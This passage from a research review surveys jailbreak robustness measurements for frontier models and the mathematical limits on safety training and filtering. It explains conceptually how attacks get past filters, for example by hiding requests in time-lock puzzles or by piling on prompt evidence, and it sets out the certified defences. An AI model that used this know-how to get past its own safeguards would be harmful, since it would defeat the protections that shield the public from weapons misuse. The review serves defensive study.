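Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. For its benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, the company tried single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks on 54 models and published the chance that one attempt succeeds. The table shows three models from November 2026, with the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

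| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so Astra's 51% could be too high or too low. If its 1.4% came entirely from a few requests on which every attack succeeds, fifty attempts on a randomly chosen request would be no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learned from each failure might do better than 51%.

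Results from Gray Swan's public contests suggest that attackers' success is very uneven. The company reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, of which 2.8% succeeded. At that average of over 1,200 attempts per person, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once if each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance. But only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and choice of target probably matter too. A developer worried about expert attackers should therefore expect them to succeed more often than the average.

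All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas FAR.AI found biology the hardest domain to break. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups tested different models, and Gray Swan counts single successes while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most of a domain.

Rankings also change with the form of the attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single messages with longer, iterative attacks on 15 models. Single messages succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4. With longer attacks, the success rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and fell for Amazon's three Nova models.

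### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute member Davies (2025) reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's December 2025 trends report, puts the improvement between model generations at roughly 40-fold. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

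The times varied widely by subject and developer. Obtaining help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies gave times from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours for the latest models from different companies. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

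FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 when it tested the model a couple of months later. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness the institute had found. It is at least as likely that the experts succeeded because they could adapt to the model's responses, which FAR.AI's prepared attacks could not do. If so, a similar effort might also break the two models that withstood the attacks.

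Six hours is close to the longest time from 2025, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show that progress has stopped. Such times are also an unreliable measure of robustness, as the institute warned when it tested Fable 5. Even seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert.

### Refused by the model or by the service?

To find out how much of a system's robustness comes from training, testers need to know whether the model or the service around it refused each request. In December Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index that makes this distinction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which applies common jailbreak techniques. The score rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The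 first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. These conditions realistically reflect what an attacker would face. But a closed model's score may depend heavily on its filters, so the overall scores are a poor way to compare the models' training.

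Counting the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals helps, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded to the blocked requests. Suppose a service's filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 95 of the 100 that get through. The whole system refuses 99.5% of the requests. The model refuses 95%, but only of the requests that the filter missed, which may be unusually well disguised.

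FAR.AI's data show how much this matters. Timm and colleagues sent each service the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often it blocked them before the model replied. The next table gives that rate, averaged over the two halves of the request set, and the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak found by random search.

| Type of threat | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
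| Biological | 100%, none found | 90%, none found | 99%, none found | 82%, none found |
| Cyber | 100%, none found | 88%, none found | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |
| Chemical | 100%, none found | 1%, none found | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, none found | 11%, none found | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100%, none found | 8%, none found | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |

Anthropic's service blocked every plain request, so this part of the test does not measure Fable 5's own refusals. For Gemini and Grok, biology was the only domain where protection held, and also the only one where the service blocked most requests. This is good evidence that filters account for much of the protection in biology, even allowing for the judges' errors.

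GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern. OpenAI's service blocked only 1% of the plain chemical requests and 8% of those about explosives, yet no attack worked reliably in either domain. Something later in the process must have stopped the attacks, but an outside tester can't tell whether it was the model's training, its reasoning, or an output filter. Grok is an exception in the other direction. Its service blocked 39% of the chemical requests, but chemistry was its cheapest domain to break. An input filter that catches plain requests may miss disguised ones.

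*RefusalBench* found a similar effect of filters in May 2026, using prompts about biological research. The same prompts produced refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. Using Anthropic's service multiplied the odds of refusal by about 21, and 99.8% of the strict refusals there carried the same safety-policy code. *RefusalBench* therefore attributes the high rate to how customers access the models, not to the models' parameters. Some of the prompts were borderline or dual-use, so a high rate partly measures over-refusal.

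### Why developers differ so much

Davies found that capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Capability also can't easily explain why one model resists jailbreaks in biology but can be jailbroken in chemistry for about $100. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its replacement, Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. The improvement in biology looks more like the result of work aimed at that domain than of greater capability.

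The weaker systems could tell whether the requests were harmful when they were stated plainly. FAR.AI asked each model to label all 360 as harmful or harmless, counting a blocked question as a harmful label. Grok 4.5 labelled 359 correctly, and the other three labelled all of them correctly. Disguised requests may be harder to recognise.

Davies credits the longer jailbreak times to companies' investment in protecting against certain kinds of misuse. This explanation fits the differences between domains, but the investment could have gone into training, filters or both.

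One comparison does suggest that training made a difference. Neither Google's service for Gemini nor SpaceXAI's for Grok blocked any plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks before the model replied. When FAR.AI repeated each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok gave harmful help at least once on 7 of the 72 more technical requests in those domains, and Gemini did so on 1. Gemini also cost two to three times as much to jailbreak in those domains. Better refusal training is the most likely reason, although a filter on Gemini's output could have had the same effect.

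Settings also affect robustness. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. A customer who switches it off to save money may therefore be using a much less robust system than the one in a published ranking.

A cleaner experiment would test every model against the same adaptive attackers, both with and without its filters. Only the developers can switch the filters off. Until they let outsiders do so, public rankings can show which products are easier to misuse, but they provide only weak evidence of how much of the difference comes from training.

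### Who runs the tests

Most of these evaluators have some commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan sells red-teaming, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used its attacks to test their models. In December, Gray Swan added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled Gray Swan Cygnet, so its own product name now appears in its rankings. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks drawn up with Nvidia and Microsoft, which develop models themselves, and Gray Swan was among the supporting partners. Cisco sells security products, so it has a reason to emphasise failures. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it red-teams models for leading developers.

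These ties don't show that any result is wrong, and some findings have support from elsewhere. The August 2026 rankings from F5, another security vendor, also had Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, 2026).

Secret test questions make independent checks harder. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. FAR.AI withholds the details of its jailbreaks, which could help attackers, but shares them on request with governments, developers and established researchers. Readers therefore can't judge whether the questions were dangerous, or whether the graders counted vague answers as successes. With public tests, such as the four in the Artificial Analysis index, a developer can train a model on the questions and raise its score without making it safer against anything else.

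Even a private test set isn't fully private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every test prompt and could use it to improve a filter before the next round. Evaluators can replace the questions regularly, but then a change in a model's score may only reflect the new questions.

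## Mathematical limits on training and filtering

Testing a system against particular attackers can't show whether some future model, with better training or a better filter, could withstand every attack. Two groups have tried to answer that question with proofs, one about models that training has made almost entirely well behaved and the other about filters that use much less computation than the models they guard.

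### A small bad component

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators. If P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a text s, then

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

The model is a mixture of a component P₋ that behaves badly in some respect and a component P₊ that behaves well, where α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. This is a natural way to describe a model that learned from many sources, some of them harmful. Safety training reduces α.

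The proof needs two more assumptions. First, each additional sentence generated by P₋ must provide, on average, at least β nats of evidence that it came from P₋ rather than P₊, however long the text already is. One nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Second, when each sentence is scored for behaviour from −1 to +1, the average score of P₋ must be at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

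A prompt changes the weights in the way that Bayes' rule prescribes:

odds of P₋ after prompt s = α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is 0.001 and β is 0.5. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the attacker needs log 999, or about 6.9 nats, to make them even. At half a nat per sentence, that takes about 14 sentences. After 20 sentences the bad component has about 96% of the weight.

To show that such a prompt exists, Wolf and colleagues consider all the texts of n sentences that P₋ might write. The evidence in these texts averages more than βn nats, so at least one of them must contain that much. They then show that once the evidence is strong enough, the whole model behaves almost exactly like P₋. For any small ε, some prompt with

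(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. With ε at 0.1, that is 22 sentences in the example.

α appears only inside a logarithm, which is worrying for developers. If adversarial training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a million, the break-even point would move only from 14 sentences to 28. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the break-even point, or about 9 for the best of 100. A standing instruction to behave well and the model's own refusals earlier in a conversation also help, because they are evidence for P₊ and the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

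### Where the guarantee stops

If α, the weight of the bad component, is exactly zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, and the theorem doesn't apply. Refusal training is unlikely to reduce α to zero, since language models normally give every possible token some probability. But giving every text a tiny probability doesn't prove that the model contains a coherent bad component whose weight persists over a long prompt. Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is a different way to avoid the harm, because even a bad component that complied with a request for help with a weapon would lack the knowledge to provide it.

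A cap on prompt length also limits the attacker. In the example, five sentences of average strength would raise the bad component's weight only to about 1.2%. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such caps could in theory work as guardrails. However, their formula gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, and a shorter prompt may work too. To prove a cap safe, a developer would need an upper limit on the evidence any sentence can carry, but β is a lower limit on the average. A tight cap would also make the model useless for reading long documents.

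The last way to prevent this is to make the components hard to tell apart. If the i-th sentence supplied 0.5/i² nats of evidence, even an infinitely long prompt would supply only about 0.8 nats, far short of the 6.9 needed. If the evidence declined more slowly, the attacker would just need a longer prompt. With 0.5/√i nats from the i-th sentence, the odds would be even after about 58 sentences.

A developer might get some of this benefit by training the model to treat bad behaviour in a prompt as a reason for caution rather than an example to follow. The attacker's sentences would then be weaker evidence for P₋. The theorem does not rule out such training working, so the main dispute is whether β stays high in a well-trained model.

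### Measuring the mixture

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the true components of a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. They fed text from the copy to the original. For a behaviour called agreeableness, the fitted values predicted a change after about three sentences, and the original started behaving badly at about that length. A standing instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

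Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 nats across the behaviours they tested, so α was below one in 60 million. But β was 5 to 20 nats per sentence, so a prompt of a few sentences was enough to bring out the bad behaviour. In the version of the model without safety training, β was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier to single out with a prompt (higher β).

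The fit is impressive, but Llama 2 is an old model, and the behaviours were attitudes, such as opposition to immigration, not help with weapons. The theorem also covers only the next sentence. One harmful sentence is much less useful to an attacker than a long, competent answer, although the shallowness of refusal training suggests that a model will often finish a harmful answer once it has started one.

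Other proofs reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) adapts a geometric argument from earlier work on adversarial robustness that bounds how much of a space is free of attacks. It assumes that the model gives meaningful answers to plausible prompts, and doesn't need Wolf's two components.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) uses the fact that if two analytic (very smooth) functions agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere. Suppose the ideal behaviour on harmful inputs and the ideal behaviour on harmless inputs come from two different analytic functions. A single model can't match the first exactly in the harmful region and the second exactly in the harmless region, because it would then have to equal both everywhere. This proves that no model can match both perfectly under the paper's assumptions, but a model could still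 come extremely close. The proof also treats inputs as points in a continuous space, whereas users can only send whole tokens.

### Messages that a filter has no time to read

Developers can put a filter in front of a model to cover any gaps left by training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much weaker than the model can't catch every harmful prompt.

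These results rely on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that its sender can prepare quickly but anyone else can open only after a set number of computing steps. The steps must run one after another, so extra processors don't speed them up. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, and the assumption is about as credible as those behind ordinary encryption, though nobody has proved it.

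An attacker can hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt, behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. A filter that could still tell such prompts from innocent ones would provide a shortcut for solving the puzzle, which the assumption rules out. The filter can't simply block everything, because Ball and colleagues require it to let ordinary users' prompts through. They also assume that those prompts are varied enough to hide a harmful request in.

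Ball and colleagues prove that for any such population of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. Under further assumptions, the result also covers filters that rewrite prompts. They also describe a case in which an output filter fails even if it runs for longer than the model, because the harm becomes apparent only after far more computation in the outside world. They acknowledge that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

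### Which models and which filters?

Ball and colleagues show only that such a model exists, by constructing one that solves the puzzle and follows the instructions inside. They admitted in 2025 that this behaviour might be contrived, but argued that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

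Gluch was more explicit about the limits in a lecture at MIT in April 2026. According to the notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), *Lecture 18*, the theorem rules out a filter that is meant to work for every model, including a malicious one, but doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem supports, concluding that the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

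The proof also requires a large gap in computing power between the model and the filter. If the model takes t steps, the proof covers filters that take fewer than about tᶜ steps, for some c between 0 and 1. If c is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter is limited to about a million. A filter that used 1% of the model's computation would take ten billion steps, far too many for the proof to cover. But a reasoning model may work for many thousands of tokens on a prompt that the filter reads once, which widens the gap in practice.

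An attack from October 2025 offers some practical evidence for the underlying weakness. Fairoze and others got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by disguising requests so that the model would have to decode them. Quanta attributes the result to filters that were too weak to decode the requests. The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attack as getting past safety training inside the models. The difference matters because if a model decodes a harmful request and still complies, an equally strong filter may be fooled too.

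Ball and colleagues also ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, undisguised, through two open filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. These failures reflect ordinary mistakes by small filters, since the prompts took little computation to read.

### A filter as strong as the model

The theorem does not settle whether a filter with as much computing power as the model could work. Ball and colleagues argue that a developer who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, while a developer who didn't trust it would face the same alignment problem with the filter. According to the lecture notes, prompts written to fool the filter might still succeed.

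Neither problem is insurmountable. A filter only has to judge requests, so a developer can train it to be far more suspicious than a useful assistant could be. But running one would roughly double the computing power needed for each request. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This goes further than their proof, because equal computing power might not be enough, and a developer who can look inside the model might need much less.

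The probe in Anthropic's 2026 safeguard can check the model's internal activity, including any that results from unlocking a hidden request. The theorem covers only filters without access to that activity, so it gives no reason to expect the probe to fail, though this doesn't make the probe secure.

Stronger versions of the theorem show that no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can work, even one more powerful than the model. They assume that the model either shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker can use. These results matter to someone guarding a model that an enemy may have tampered with, but much less to a company filtering its own model.

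### From existence to cost

Both theorems describe attacks that not only exist but also take little effort to find. Ball's hidden prompts take about as long to produce as innocent ones. Wolf's prompts are short, and Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component will work, so the attacker hardly has to search.

The assumptions can be hard for an attacker to meet. The attacker needs a good imitation of the bad component, which is easy to make by fine-tuning an open-weight model and much harder to make for a closed one. Without it, the attacker has to find a few suitable sentences among an astronomical number. For Ball's result, the attacker needs a model that will unlock the hidden request and obey it.

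Neither theorem determines how much it costs to attack an ordinary closed model, so both are consistent with large differences in robustness between products. For example, FAR.AI's random search found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Fable 5. The theorems also don't determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute, which Howe and colleagues measured for classifiers.

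*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) poses the question of whether a model can produce a harmful response to a given prompt with more than a set probability. Finding one such response proves that it can. An exhaustive search that finds none could in theory rule this out, but a search that stops early without finding one leaves the question open.

### Proofs in the defender's favour

Some researchers have proved that a defence works, usually against a narrow class of attack. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies that small changes such as swapping synonyms won't alter a model's prediction. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers certificates against random changes to a prompt, rather than changes chosen to cause harm.

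Two older defences have guarantees against jailbreaks that add text to a request. One of them, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. If each copy has an independent 80% chance of defeating the attack, a majority of nine copies defeats it about 98% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a guarantee of this kind, assuming that changing enough characters in the added text usually breaks the attack and that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes.

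The other defence, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from a prompt in many different ways and rejects the prompt if a safety filter flags any of the shortened versions. If the filter would flag the original request, an attacker can't get it past this defence by adding a limited number of tokens.

Both guarantees are of little use against a jailbreak that works through its meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such attacks and found that erase-and-check let 13.16% succeed whether it erased about 40 tokens or about 198. With SmoothLLM, successful attacks on Phi-4-14b rose from 24 to 38 in 100. The paper suggests that SmoothLLM's random changes disturbed the wording the model had learned to refuse but left the meaning intact. The increase was statistically significant for that model but didn't appear in the strongly aligned models, so it could partly be chance.

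A broader guarantee is possible for a system with a narrow job. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system releases it only if

log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ k · N

where N is the length of the answer and k sets the strictness. After up to T proposals, the system gives up. Any answer it releases therefore satisfies L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), so for every possible prompt

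P(system gives y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, because G never sees the prompt. However clever the attacker's wording, it can't raise the limit.

In a medical system built on Llama-3-8B, limiting the probability of each off-topic answer in the test set to one in 100,000 reduced the score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of one in ten billion reduced it to 47.7%. The limit applies to each exact wording, but a forbidden answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and their probabilities add up. Emde and colleagues also note that the guide model, G, may not distinguish good advice from its opposite. The method can keep a medical assistant from discussing tax fraud, but a general-purpose assistant has no comparably narrow subject, and one that must discuss chemistry needs a guide model that covers chemistry.

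Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid restricting the subject by using several models. Suppose there are k models and at least s of them are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer y from it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y) / (average of all k)

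The algorithm rarely accepts an answer that only one model would be likely to give. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if three of five models each give an unsafe answer once in a million times, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the other two.

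However, the algorithm abstains from answering when the models disagree. If each round has a 30% chance of accepting an answer, the algorithm abstains about 3% of the time after ten rounds. At 1% per round, it abstains about 90% of the time. The chance could be this low even for harmless language models, whose exact answers may overlap very little. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a method meant to identify and exclude unsafe models, and adds a guarantee that the system will keep producing answers.

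Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help more against a backdoor planted in a few models than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. If one jailbreak makes all five models answer harmfully half the time, the guaranteed upper bound on the risk after ten rounds is 500%, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 100%.
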